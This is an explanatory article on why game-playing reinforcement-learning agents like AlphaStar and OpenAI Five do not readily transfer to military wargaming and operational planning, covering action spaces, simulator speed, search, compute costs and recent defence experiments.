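# Obstacles to transferring game-playing agents to military strategy and planning

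## What did game-playing agents achieve, and what would transfer mean?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. Modern agents learn how to choose them through extensive play. Between 2016 and 2019, these programs beat the best human players of the board game Go and the world champions of the video game Dota 2, and overtook nearly everyone who plays the video game StarCraft II competitively. Armed forces took an interest because they use games too. Prussian officers devised the modern wargame in the 1820s, and military staffs have since used wargames to train officers, test plans and choose equipment. If a program could outplay champions at a game about commanding armies, perhaps the same methods could help plan a real operation. Researchers call applying methods from one setting to another *transfer*.

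### How an agent learns to play

In a game small enough to follow by hand, two players each have one piece on a five-by-five board, with home squares in opposite corners. They take turns moving one square up, down, left or right, and a player wins by reaching the other's home square or landing on the other's piece. A situation is the position of both pieces plus whose turn it is, so there are at most 25 × 24 × 2 = 1,200 situations. The *action space*, meaning all the actions open to a player at one decision, contains at most four moves. The *reward* is the number the agent learns to maximise, here 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move.

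The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action. For a game this size it can be a table with 1,200 rows, one per situation, each giving a probability for every legal move. At the start, all the moves in a row are equally likely. After each game, the training program slightly raises the probabilities of the moves the agent made if it won, and lowers them if it lost. Many bad moves occur in won games, so a single result is almost no evidence about which moves were good. Over many thousands of games, though, bad moves occur more often in losses, and the table gradually comes to favour good ones. This trial and error is called *reinforcement learning* (RL). In textbooks the policy is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and the goal of RL is to find the π with the largest expected sum of rewards.

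The agent also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the agent or an earlier version of it, so the opponent improves as the agent does and no human experts are needed. But self-play can cycle through the same strategies without producing a better player. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing a copy that favours rock learns to play paper, the next copy learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Designers guard against this by keeping old versions among the opponents.

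*Search* is another way to pick a move, and in its basic form it needs no training. The program copies the current position, tries a move on the copy, plays on to the end with more or less random moves, and records who won. It repeats this thousands of times and chooses the move with the best record. Monte Carlo tree search, which transformed computer Go after 2006, mostly tries moves that have done well so far but keeps sampling the neglected ones. Search depends on a *forward model*, a program that takes a situation and the chosen actions and returns the next situation. For the five-by-five game, this is a few lines of code. The model must run fast, and the program must be able to copy it in mid-game. RL is less demanding because it can learn from games that always start at the beginning, but it needs a great many of them.

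A table with an entry for every position is practical only for simple games. Go has roughly 10^170 positions, so researchers replace the table with a neural network that takes a description of the situation and returns move probabilities. The network can handle positions that did not come up in training, provided they resemble ones that did.

### The results of 2016 to 2019

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one, and in 2017 it beat the champion Ke Jie. Experts had thought that level of play was at least ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used a single method to learn chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement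 Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional chess program it played, examined 70 million. AlphaZero's trained network judged positions well enough to make up for the difference.

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and directs up to hundreds of units, seeing only the enemy units that their own units can see. DeepMind's agent for it, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, according to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). Imitation alone put the agent above 84% of human players, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning in a "league",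 an elaborate form of self-play in which some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The final version played anonymously on the game's official online system and reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues note that the anonymous matches did not test whether people who met the agent repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

DeepMind stressed in *AlphaStar* (2019) that its agent had played the full game without restrictions. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, played with some restrictions. In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought its equipment. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the agent played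 its current self in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 29 teams beat it. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, it won about 99.0%.

AlphaGo and AlphaZero searched ahead before every move, while AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose actions directly from their policies. The two video-game agents therefore needed a game engine that could run enough matches, but not a forward model that could be copied to simulate possible moves.

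### What a military staff does

Planning an operation is slower than playing any of these games and more of a group effort. Suppose a brigade of a few thousand soldiers is ordered to take a river crossing within two days. Its staff first considers what the higher commander wants the crossing for, how much time and force the brigade has, and what it knows about the enemy and the ground. The staff then drafts several *courses of action*, or candidate plans, such as an assault on the bridge or a night crossing upstream with a feint at the bridge. Officers play each one through against the enemy's likely responses, compare them for speed, risk and losses, and recommend one to the commander. The commander chooses, often after changing something, and the staff writes the order that tells each unit what to do and when. Armies differ in how they name and number these steps.

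Playing a plan through in this way is one use of wargaming. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame by its players, whose decisions shape events and who must then respond to the consequences. Deciding what happens when the players' moves conflict is called *adjudication*, and it can be done by rules, an umpire or a computer. A *combat simulation* is software that computes movement, detection and losses. It can supply the outcomes in a wargame, but the Ministry insists that it is not the wargame itself. Wargames are cheaper to set up than simulations are to build, but they take up decision-makers' time and are seldom run many times, whereas analysts can run a simulation repeatedly with small variations.

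Wargames played by people can expose flaws in military plans. In 1905 the British Major General Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a German attack on France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The result reached Parliament and led to new mobilisation plans. Such exercises are nearly useless for training a learning agent, though, because nobody can run one a million times. The nearest military counterpart to the StarCraft II engine is the combat simulation.

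### What could transfer

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) commissioned *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) to examine which techniques from recent research apply to wargames and which problems in actual wargames the AI of the time could handle. The answers depend on what is supposed to transfer, and there are three candidates.

The trained agent itself is one thing that might transfer, but its prospects are poor. OpenAI Five's network takes in about 16,000 values that describe Dota 2 heroes, buildings and terrain, and it returns Dota 2 actions. It has no input for a tank battalion. Even within Dota 2, when the game or the network's design changed, the engineers had to rework the trained network, in a procedure they called "surgery", and then continue training. Berner and colleagues did this more than twenty times in ten months, and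 they credit it with letting them move to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. A skilled team can therefore keep a trained agent working through modest revisions to a game, but nothing in the record suggests that the agent could transfer to a different activity.

The training method transfers much better than the trained agent. AlphaZero's algorithm worked in three board games, with separate training for each. Goodman and colleagues point out that the RL algorithm behind OpenAI Five had already been used in simulated robot control. Transfer in this sense means building a new agent from scratch in a military simulation and paying for training again.

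Tactics can transfer without the software, because people can learn them from an agent and use them themselves. According to Plaat, Go professionals study AlphaGo's games and try to learn from its unusual moves. In the military equivalent, an agent would find a new way of combining drones and artillery in simulation, and officers would then examine it, try it on exercise and teach it. But a tactic found in simulation may depend on the simulation's errors. Go players don't have this problem because the program uses the same rules as the real game.

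Dstl and its partners in other countries mainly wanted to discover tactics. The goals that Goodman and colleagues record include finding tactics that get better results from existing forces and suggesting ways to use equipment still under consideration. Dstl and its partners also hoped for wargames that gave results faster, more cheaply or of higher quality. Dstl was not proposing to use AlphaStar itself in a headquarters. The study's first question concerns techniques because they were the means to these goals.

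### How close are the games to wargames?

To find out which results might carry over, Goodman and colleagues compared games with wargames. They considered only computer-moderated wargames and based the comparison on two commercial titles, *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations* and *Flashpoint Campaigns*, and two packages made for defence users. They listed fourteen features that make a game hard, such as the number of possible actions, the amount of hidden information and the role of chance. They then rated six research environments on each feature, using a rough three-step scale from similar to dissimilar. The environments included Atari-style arcade games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move robot bodies. The table gives some of the underlying comparisons.

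| Feature | The two commercial wargames | StarCraft II and Dota 2 | Chess and Go | Atari-style games | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Fog of war | Fog of war | None | None | None |
| Chance | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Success | Points scale | Win or lose | Win or lose | Points scale | Points scale |
| Opponent | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts | Does not adapt | Does not adapt |
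| Starting position | Varies | Varies | Fixed | Varies | Fixed |
| Two sides | Unequal | Unequal | Equal | One player | One player |

*Fog of war* here means that players know nothing about forces their own units cannot observe. Dota 2, StarCraft II and other real-time strategy games came out closest to wargames overall. Robot control came out furthest, and Goodman and colleagues advise caution in borrowing from research in that field. Arcade games, however, are a better model for how wargames score success and how much their scenarios vary. Games also differ in how unequal the sides are. Two StarCraft II players may command different races, but they start from similar positions with the same goal, whereas the sides in a wargame usually differ in forces, position and objective.

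This comparison is useful for choosing which research to read, but it is a weaker forecast of success, because a single mismatch may make an agent fail even if the other thirteen features line up. The grid also omits two of the things that mattered most to the famous results. Goodman and colleagues call a fast, copyable forward model a key aspect of difficulty, but left it out because they did not consider it strictly part of the game. They thought of adding the availability of recorded play only after they had finished grading, and AlphaStar had started from nearly a million recorded games. They also understated how closely AlphaStar's setting resembles a wargame. They describe AlphaStar as learning from pixels, and so judge OpenAI Five, which received ready-made data on units, the better guide for wargames. Vinyals and colleagues state that AlphaStar received a list of units as well.

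They were cautiously optimistic. They wrote that many wargames are not fundamentally harder than StarCraft played to a high standard, but that wargames differ from StarCraft and come in many kinds, and that few would justify an effort on DeepMind's scale. They expected early successes to come in small scenarios with a clear objective.

The objections analysts usually raised before 2022 start from those differences, and Goodman and colleagues had already touched on most of them. An operation offers far more possible orders than a game offers moves. Military simulators tend to run slowly and often cannot be copied mid-run, so an agent gets too little practice. The simulator's combat model may be wrong, in which case the agent learns plans that suit the simulator but not a real war. There are few detailed records of real operations to imitate. Real fog of war includes deliberate deception and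 late or garbled reports. Agents often fail when the opponent or scenario differs from those they met in training. There is no agreed way to express the aim of an operation, including its casualties and politics, as one number. A commander may be unable to check why a neural network recommends a plan, and so have no reason to trust it. Finally, many wargames exist to exercise human judgement, so an agent that merely wins them may be of little help.

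## How much larger is an operational plan than a move in a game?

A Go player chooses one of at most 361 points and then waits for a reply. An officer planning the river crossing has to tell every unit where to go, by which route, when to start and what to attack, and the orders have to work together. This raises doubt that any program could search so many possible plans or learn which ones are good. But StarCraft II also has an enormous number of possibilities, and AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in it. How serious the obstacle is depends on how many of the possible plans an agent can safely ignore.

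### Counting the options

Goodman and colleagues roughly estimated the sizes of the action spaces in the games they compared. Chess and Go offer about 10^2 to 10^3 moves at a time. A Dota 2 player controls a single hero and may have up to 80,000 actions available, or about 10^5. StarCraft II has about 10^8 if an action is a mouse command, and more than 10^10 if it is a set of orders for all the player's units. For the wargames *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations* and *Flashpoint Campaigns*, they give only a lower bound, also 10^10.

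The *branching factor* is the number of positions that can be reached in one move. In Go it equals the number of legal moves. In a wargame it is larger than the number of legal moves, because the same attack can end with different losses on each side, or with a unit losing its nerve. A program that searches ahead therefore has to simulate a promising order several times to estimate how good it is on average.

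Difficulty also grows with the number of decisions in a game. Goodman and colleagues estimate about 10^5 for *Command*, assuming one action a second for two or three hours, although that works out closer to 10^4. In *Flashpoint Campaigns*, a player makes perhaps ten decisions, each time giving orders to every unit. Between decisions, 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time pass, during which the game's software controls the units' movement, targeting and retreats.

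Two wargames with similarly vast action spaces can differ a thousandfold in how often the player decides. Goodman and colleagues think this split between tactical and strategic decisions matters more than the raw counts. Planning the river crossing resembles *Flashpoint*, where the player makes a few very large decisions, while steering one aircraft through the battle resembles *Command*. An agent can also handle only the tactical or only the strategic decisions. One early project Goodman and colleagues suggest is software that moves the units while a person sets the strategy.

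### Why the totals mislead

The number of possible positions is an even worse guide to difficulty than the number of possible moves. One estimate gives StarCraft II 10^1685 positions, against 10^170 for Go, yet agents have learned to play StarCraft II well.

Goodman and colleagues explain this with what they call local continuity. In StarCraft II or a wargame, moving a tank ten metres usually changes very little, so what an agent learns in one position roughly holds in many others. In chess, moving a pawn one square can expose the queen, so neighbouring positions may have opposite results. Atari games also have local continuity. An Atari screen can show about 10^70,000 different images, but DeepMind's agent played from simplified images, of which only 10^6,000 are possible, with no noticeable loss of performance.

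Local continuity has exceptions. An infantry company that moves a few metres out of a dense wood and into the enemy's view has changed the battle. The agent must learn that the edge of the wood matters and that most other small movements do not. This is hard, but the difficulty has little to do with the total number of positions.

### From one unit to ten

In *Flashpoint Campaigns*, a move order consists of a destination and up to three waypoints, each of which can be any hexagon ("hex") on the map. Goodman and colleagues calculate that a map of 100 hexes allows 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10^8 possible paths for one unit. Any unit's path can be combined with any other's, so ten units have (10^8)^10 = 10^80 joint orders. No computer could check a noticeable fraction of them. Most are absurd, with routes that double back on themselves, for example, and many others differ by only one hex.

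How much this matters depends on the algorithm. Standard Monte Carlo tree search works from a list of the available actions, and 10^8 is already too many for such methods. A neural network can avoid the list by choosing an order in pieces. OpenAI Five's network had one output for the type of action, such as move or attack, and others for the details. In the same way, an agent could pick the ten units' waypoints and destinations one at a time, making 40 choices, each among 100 hexes, instead of one choice among 10^80 plans.

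That makes the choice computable, but not easy to learn. An agent that starts by choosing at random will almost never make forty choices that add up to a sensible attack. One way around this is to start from recorded human play, as AlphaStar did. The other ways make the problem smaller.

### Scripts in place of orders

In *action abstraction*, the agent chooses from a short list of scripted tactics. Suppose officers write five scripts for a land unit: advance on the objective, hold, seek high ground, take cover, and withdraw. The agent picks a script for each unit, and the script computes the route. Ten units then have 5^10 joint choices, or about 10 million. If the agent evaluates each unit's choice separately, it has only 50 unit-and-script pairs to consider.

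According to Goodman and colleagues, scripts speed up learning or search by orders of magnitude but reduce flexibility. The winners of contests in MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for researchers, had a tenth of a second or less for each decision. They mostly chose among scripts for their units and used little direct reinforcement learning.

An agent that chooses among scripts cannot carry out a manoeuvre that no script contains. If the best approach to the bridge runs along a stream bed, and every script avoids stream beds, the agent will never find that route. This is a problem for Dstl, which hoped agents would discover new tactics. The agent can still surprise its designers by withdrawing where an expert would hold, but only by using manoeuvres that experts wrote.

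Designers can loosen the restriction by letting the agent tune numbers inside a script, such as the odds it requires before attacking. They can also let an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing candidates, pick the scripts from a larger pool. In one comparison that Goodman and colleagues describe, this gave slightly better results than scripts chosen by experts. Another approach drafts a plan with scripts, then uses the remaining computing time to adjust the units closest to the enemy, where a small change matters most.

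### Treating units separately

Going from 10 million joint choices to 50 pairs also loses coordination. Suppose that two companies can take the bridge together, but that either would be destroyed if it attacked alone. A joint attack scores 1, a lone attack −1 and no attack 0. Early in training, each company picks among five scripts at random, so it attacks one time in five. Attacking then earns a company 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. Not attacking earns −0.2, because the other company sometimes attacks alone. If each company learns only from its own averages, both learn not to attack, even though a joint attack is the best plan.

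*Combinatorial bandits* are a partial solution. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts must divide coins between the machine that has paid best and those hardly tried. In the military version, each unit has its own row of machines, one per script. In every round the program picks a script for each unit, combines them into a joint order and simulates the result. It then records the score for each unit's script and for the joint order. In later rounds it can repeat the best joint order so far or assemble a new one.

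In the bridge example, a random round picks the joint attack one time in 25. The program then records that order with a score of 1 and can return to it. With ten units, a random round picks a particular combination only about once in 10 million, so the program has to rely mostly on the separate averages. Goodman and colleagues recommend the method for fairly small numbers of units.

One proposal for larger forces is to sort units into types, by position, equipment or damage, and give every unit of a type the same script. With three types and five scripts, there are 125 combinations, whether the force has ten units or a thousand. But a feint at the bridge requires some infantry to act differently from otherwise identical infantry, which a coarse sorting rules out. All these search methods also need a forward model to simulate each candidate order.

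### Managers and workers

Armies reduce the problem with a chain of command, and *hierarchical reinforcement learning* uses a similar arrangement. In a *feudal network*, one neural network (the manager) periodically sets a goal, and another (the worker) acts at every step and receives reward for reaching that goal. If the manager sets a goal every 50 steps, it makes 200 decisions in a game of 10,000 steps. The worker's task is also easier because its goal is close.

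The idea has worked in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where ordinary reinforcement learning scores very little because the player must do many things right before earning any points. Goodman and colleagues report that a feudal agent's manager learned to set useful goals there, such as picking up a key or reaching a ladder. They proposed a feudal network for wargames but had not built it. They speculated that about 100 processors and five graphics chips (GPUs) might train it in 12 hours, given a fast simulator and recorded human games.

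A hierarchy can also miss opportunities. A worker whose goal is to hold a hill gets no reward for seizing an undefended bridge nearby unless the manager detects the bridge and changes the worker's goal.

### What military experiments have shown

Goodman and colleagues considered some small scenarios tractable, such as a submarine hunt by two or three destroyers or a company's attempt to seize and hold an objective. They considered an assault on a large archipelago with sea and air support less suitable. Two later projects give some idea of how much hierarchy and short action lists can increase the size of tractable scenarios.

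*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a planned hierarchy of three levels. An "operator" controls one unit, a "manager" directs a group of three to five, and a "commander" directs the managers. The work uses Atlatl, a deliberately simple turn-based wargame on hexes, where scoring is based on kills, losses and holding towns. Earlier agents in Atlatl had done poorly as scenarios grew.

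Part of the design chooses among several ready-made behaviours, some scripted and some learned. For each behaviour, a separate network predicts the final score if the agent's side keeps following it against a particular enemy. Whenever a unit has to act, the program uses the behaviour with the best prediction. This is another form of action abstraction, with whole policies in place of scripts. The combination scored 62.6% better than the best single behaviour, and adding behaviours that were weak overall still helped. Black and Darken do not say which scenarios or how many games that percentage is based on.

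Another part limits the operator's view to a 7-by-7 grid centred on its unit, with more distant forces summarised in the outer ring, so the input stays the same size however large the map is. The test used a 10-by-10 board with two to four units a side, one town and 30 phases of play. Each agent trained for 2 million steps and then played 1,000 games. The scripted baseline averaged 813.75 points, an agent that saw the whole board 1,095.6, and the agent with the local view 1,070.5. Both learning agents beat the script by about a third, and the local view lowered the score by only about 2%. But both agents trained and played from a single starting position.

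With random starting positions, the agents with a local view learned much faster than the one that saw everything. Black and Darken had not yet compared the local-view agents with the script and said they might not beat it. In a companion paper for NATO, Black and Darken (2024) list the manager and commander levels as the next steps, so they had tested only the bottom level of the approach they hoped would scale to virtually any scenario. They also caution that the best solution to a problem divided in this way may not be the best solution to the original problem.

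Dstl's Machine Speed Command and Control project used larger scenarios and a flatter design. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained agents to play the enemy, Red, so that planners could see how an opponent might respond to their own force, Blue. Each Red unit chooses among only five actions: move 2 km north, south, east or west, or use its weapon. The unit does not choose a route, and it has no separate choice of target.

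In a coastal defence scenario, Red's aircraft, artillery and frigate tried to stop Blue tanks and a frigate from capturing territory. The simulator was *Command: Modern Operations*, from the same series as the wargame in the 2020 survey. After 10.8 million training steps, the best agent won 85% of its games against a Blue force that followed one fixed plan. In an air scenario, Red tried to destroy Blue armour before it could capture two bridges. That agent trained for 40 million steps in a simpler simulator, RET, and won 91% of 200 test games, while a plan written by a person won 27%.

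The air scenario had about 20 Red units and installations. Five actions for each would make roughly 10^14 combinations at every step, so choosing actions unit by unit was a practical necessity. The units still coordinated, with aircraft waiting at the edge of Blue's missile range until all those equipped to attack air defences could strike together, and fighters protecting the satellite ground station that kept Red informed. This is good evidence that simple choices for each unit can produce joint tactics when the units train together. Training and testing took about 35 hours for the coastal scenario and 16 for the air scenario, on one rented machine with a single GPU. But the air battle lasted one simulated hour, and Chance and colleagues list greater scale as future work.

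Training agents for commercial games also takes less computation than it used to. Generals.io is a browser game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy's base, seeing only the cells next to their own. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate strong human players and then used self-play for 36 hours on one GPU. The agent ranked among the best 25 players on the one-against-one leaderboard, in the top 0.003%, but won only about 10% of its games against the top five. By comparison, AlphaStar's league ran for 14 days with 16 specialised processors for each agent.

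A player of Generals.io, however, moves one army at a time to a neighbouring cell. On a 20-by-20 board the network chooses among 3,600 options, far fewer than in Dota 2. The result suggests that small wargames are now affordable for a university laboratory, but it does not solve the problem of joint orders. Hand-written tactics also remain competitive at this scale. The agent won only 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, which a hobbyist wrote without machine learning.

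### What the games leave out

A larger agent of the same kind would still miss some features of an operation, such as the different speeds at which land, sea and air forces work. A jet at 900 km/h crosses a 2-km cell in 8 seconds, while a tank column at 30 km/h takes four minutes. With a 10-second step, as in the air scenario, the column makes 24 decisions in that time, and nearly all of them change nothing. With a four-minute step, the air battle might be over in a few decisions. One remedy is the *option*, a course of action, such as a flanking attack, that lasts for as many steps as it needs. Options let units decide at different intervals, but the designer or the agent has to find the right ones. Cyber operations and intelligence add more timescales, and Chance and colleagues had not yet included either.

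Because of logistics, one day's orders limit the next day's. StarCraft II has an economy, but its tanks never run out of fuel or shells. A real battalion that advances 60 km needs fuel lorries behind it, on roads that other units also need. RET leaves out fuel, food and maintenance. That omission may do little harm in a one-hour battle, but over a fortnight supply can determine which plans are possible.

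Long campaigns are hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are delayed. Length alone is not a barrier, since two days in 10-second steps is 17,280 steps, fewer than the 10^5 or more that Goodman and colleagues estimate for a Dota 2 match. Most reinforcement learning multiplies a future reward by a discount factor, often 0.99, for each step before it arrives. At the start of a one-hour battle of 360 steps, a reward at the end counts for 0.99^360, or about 3% of its value. At the start of a two-day operation, it counts for about 10^−75 of its value, effectively nothing. Designers can push the factor closer to 1, but then the agent has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions earned the reward. If bombing a railway leaves the enemy short of shells ten days later, very little in the data connects the two. Hierarchy helps because a manager that decides once every few hours has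 far fewer actions to sort through.

Finally, wars often have more than two sides. With two sides and one winner, whatever hurts the opponent helps the agent, and self-play relies on that. This may not hold when there is a third party. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a neutral force that may join either side depending on events, and note that a player who cannot win may still decide who does. In 2020 they found little research on such games, especially those where players can talk to each other. Straka and Schmid cite a later exception, a 2022 agent from Meta that combined reinforcement learning with a language model to play *Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. Its negotiations all concern a small set of moves on a fixed map. In a real crisis, a neutral government can close its airspace, lend a port, leak a plan or enter the war, and someone has to decide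 beforehand which of these the agent can consider.

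## Why can agents not simply practise in military simulators?

Armed forces already have software that simulates battles, so an agent could in principle learn the river crossing by fighting it millions of times. Goodman and colleagues report that earlier attempts to use modern AI with existing wargames ran into trouble because the software was slow, had no clean way for an agent to connect, and made it hard for a program to copy a battle in progress. How much each problem matters depends on whether the agent learns from finished battles or searches ahead in the current one.

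### Finished battles and copied battles

In reinforcement learning, the agent can fight every practice battle from start to finish, but search has to return to the middle of a battle to compare possible moves. For example, if one company is across the river and the enemy still holds the bridge, the program copies this situation, sends the reserve to the bridge in one copy and to the upstream crossing in another, and simulates what follows.

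Another difference is that RL uses the simulator during training, long before the operation, while search uses it before every decision. Goodman and colleagues consider search especially useful when the program has between 40 milliseconds and a couple of minutes to choose an action. A brigade staff has hours, which ought to favour search.

AlphaZero combined search with a learned policy in a method known as *expert iteration*. At each position, search usually finds a better move than the policy would have chosen. Training shifts the policy towards that move, and the next round of search starts from the improved policy. The agent learns more from each game this way, but it has to simulate hundreds of continuations at every move, so the method depends on a fast, copyable forward model.

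### What the famous agents used

Each AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft II during the 14 days of the league. That is about 5,200 times faster than a person plays, counting all the copies of the game that ran at once. OpenAI Five trained for ten months on 51,000 conventional processors.

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, simulated 800 continuations before each move in Go, chess and shogi. It used 1,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, to play against itself and another 16 to train on the results. Goodman and colleagues estimated that one such run would cost about $288,000, assuming 36 hours of training at the 2019 rental price of $8 an hour per TPU. They put the cost of training an Atari agent, which needed 40 TPUs for 12 hours, at $3,840. These estimates leave out the experiments that come before a final run. For AlphaStar, they cite an estimate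 of several million dollars, including the cost of 30 PhD-level employees.

Goodman and colleagues worried that a defence ministry would have to spend this much again for every wargame. They judged OpenAI Five's approach too expensive to be the best choice for wargaming, partly because its reward also needed so much tuning. But the computation needed for training was already falling. AlphaZero needed an eighth of the computation of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and the Generals.io agent was later trained on a single GPU.

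### The same numbers for a theatre scenario

The figures in this example are illustrative. If a StarCraft II game lasts ten minutes, 200 years of play is about 10.5 million games. If a theatre scenario, a simulated campaign across a whole region, takes one hour to run, one machine would need about 1,200 years to complete the same number of runs. To finish in 14 days, the developers would have to run about 31,000 copies at once.

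That is a lot of computing, but it is feasible. If one copy costs five cents an hour to run, the total is about $530,000. If each copy needs a whole server, the price could be twenty times higher. Either sum covers only one agent, and a large change to the scenario may require spending much of it again.

Suppose that a program searches by running 800 simulations per decision, like MuZero. A decision takes 0.8 seconds if each simulation takes a millisecond, and 13 minutes and 20 seconds if each takes a second. At the slower speed, a staff that makes ten decisions in an operation would wait a little over two hours in total, which is tolerable. But expert iteration repeats the search at every decision of every practice game. A million games of ten decisions each would take about 93 machine-days at a millisecond per simulation and about 250 machine-years at a second.

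Even one second is optimistic for a slow simulator. AlphaZero and MuZero look only a little further ahead in each simulation and then use a neural network to estimate who will win. A program without such a network plays each simulated battle to its end. At an hour per battle, the 800 simulations for one decision would take 33 days.

Extra machines help search less than they help reinforcement learning. Practice games are independent, so 1,000 copies of a simulator produce nearly 1,000 times as much play. But in Monte Carlo tree search, the results of earlier simulations determine which orders the program tries next. If it ran 800 simulations at once, it would lose that guidance.

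### Many slow copies

OpenAI Five is the strongest evidence that agents can learn from a slow simulator. Its Dota 2 games ran at about half normal speed, and OpenAI had no copyable forward model. A typical match lasts about 45 minutes, so a full match took about an hour and a half to simulate, longer than the theatre scenario above. OpenAI compensated by running a very large number of games in parallel.

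However, a theatre simulation gives an agent less to learn from. In an hour and a half of computing, a Dota 2 match produces tens of thousands of decisions and their consequences. In the same time, a wargame in which the player gives orders every half hour of simulated time may produce only ten, because most of the computing goes to simulating what happens between orders. An agent that makes fewer decisions also has fewer to get right, so it may need fewer examples. Nobody has tested this by training an agent on a full theatre campaign.

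Agents for small military scenarios have needed far less practice than AlphaStar. If each of the 40 million training steps in Dstl's air scenario was 10 seconds of battle, the agent fought about 110,000 one-hour battles, or nearly 13 years of fighting. Providing that practice in 14 days would take about 330 copies of a simulator running in real time, compared with 31,000 for AlphaStar's. But the Dstl agent only had to beat one fixed plan, whereas AlphaStar had to beat strong players with many different strategies.

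Testing a plan that people have already written takes even fewer runs. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a lucky sighting of a camouflaged tank column, which might happen in 5% of games and change the whole result. Three games played by people have only a 14% chance of including that event. With 59 runs, the chance rises to 95%, and a single machine could finish 59 one-hour runs in two and a half days. Comparing similar plans takes more runs, and an analyst would need roughly 1,600 of each to tell a plan that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50%. A simulator that is far too slow to train an agent to invent plans can therefore still help a staff check its own.

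### Why military simulators fit badly

Developers built most military simulators for people to watch and operate. Such a program may redraw the map every time a unit moves and look up a missile's range in a database every time someone fires. A human player doesn't notice the delay, but over millions of battles it uses up most of the computing time, so Goodman and colleagues call it essential that a simulator can run "headless", without graphics or expensive database access. Sometimes this feature costs extra. The Dstl project had to use the Professional Edition of *Command: Modern Operations* to train its coastal defence agent, and the licence fees were a major limitation. Parallel training can multiply these fees, depending on how the vendor charges for copies.

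The agent also needs an interface to the simulator that lists the units with their positions and condition, lists the orders each unit can carry out, and lets the agent advance the clock. Without one, the agent has to learn to read the screen and use the mouse, as a person would, before it can learn any tactics. Goodman and colleagues advise against learning from the screen, because the simulator already holds the same information as data.

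Copying a simulated battle is hard because the program has to duplicate every unit, every missile in flight and every order not yet carried out. If a copied battalion still points to the original's ammunition list, the original loses shells when the copy fires in an imagined attack. Programmers can avoid such errors by making each change produce a new version of the data instead of altering it in place. This design is easy to choose at the start but very difficult to add to a large old simulator.

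People who run wargames also sometimes need to return to an earlier point in a game. If a lucky missile sinks the only aircraft carrier in the first hour, the organisers may want to note the result, go back and continue as though it had missed. Goodman and colleagues say that computer-moderated wargames always let them do this. But a restore feature that is fast enough for an umpire may be too slow for search. If restoring a saved battle takes 30 seconds, a search that does so 800 times spends 6 hours and 40 minutes on restoring alone.

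Another way to return to a position is to replay the battle from the beginning with the same orders and random events. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's collection of games for AI research, makes this possible by treating chance as an extra player and recording its moves. If a simulator takes an hour to run a battle, though, returning to the halfway point takes half an hour each time.

Some researchers cannot get access to a suitable simulator. According to *Training Environment for High Performance*, a 2025 paper about simulators for high-performance aircraft, commercial programs such as DCS World are cheap and let users design missions, but developers cannot directly alter their physics. The paper also reports that Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing own powerful, detailed simulations, but distribution restrictions prevent most research teams from using them.

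### A simulator designed for agents

Goodman and colleagues' main recommendation was a common interface between the AI and the wargame, so that researchers could try one algorithm on many wargames. They sketched the functions a wargame would offer to any agent.

| Function | What it does | Example from the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | Gives orders to a list of units | Send one company to the bridge and another upstream |
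| Step | Moves the simulated clock forward | Advance ten minutes |
| Copy | Duplicates the whole situation | Try committing the reserve without affecting the real game |
| Observation filter | Reports only what a particular unit can see | Show the view of the company on the far bank |
| Belief injection | Adds an assumption about what the player cannot see | Suppose that there are enemy tanks in the wood |

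The last two functions keep a program from using hidden information when it searches ahead. An ordinary copy of the battle includes the enemy's hidden tanks, so the program could plan around forces that its side had not detected. With an observation filter, it starts from what its own units can see. It can then inject a guess about the rest, simulate an order, and repeat with other guesses.

A wargame's core design should include the apply and step functions and the ability to run headless. The copy function is optional, because RL can manage without it and adding it to old software may take a prohibitive amount of work. Goodman and colleagues thought that having a supplier adapt a commercial wargame would bring existing features and experienced engineers, though the ministry might lose some control over the software and its updates. They particularly recommended building a new platform.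 Land, sea and air wargames all need units, command structures and rules for what each side can see, so one platform would cost less than several.

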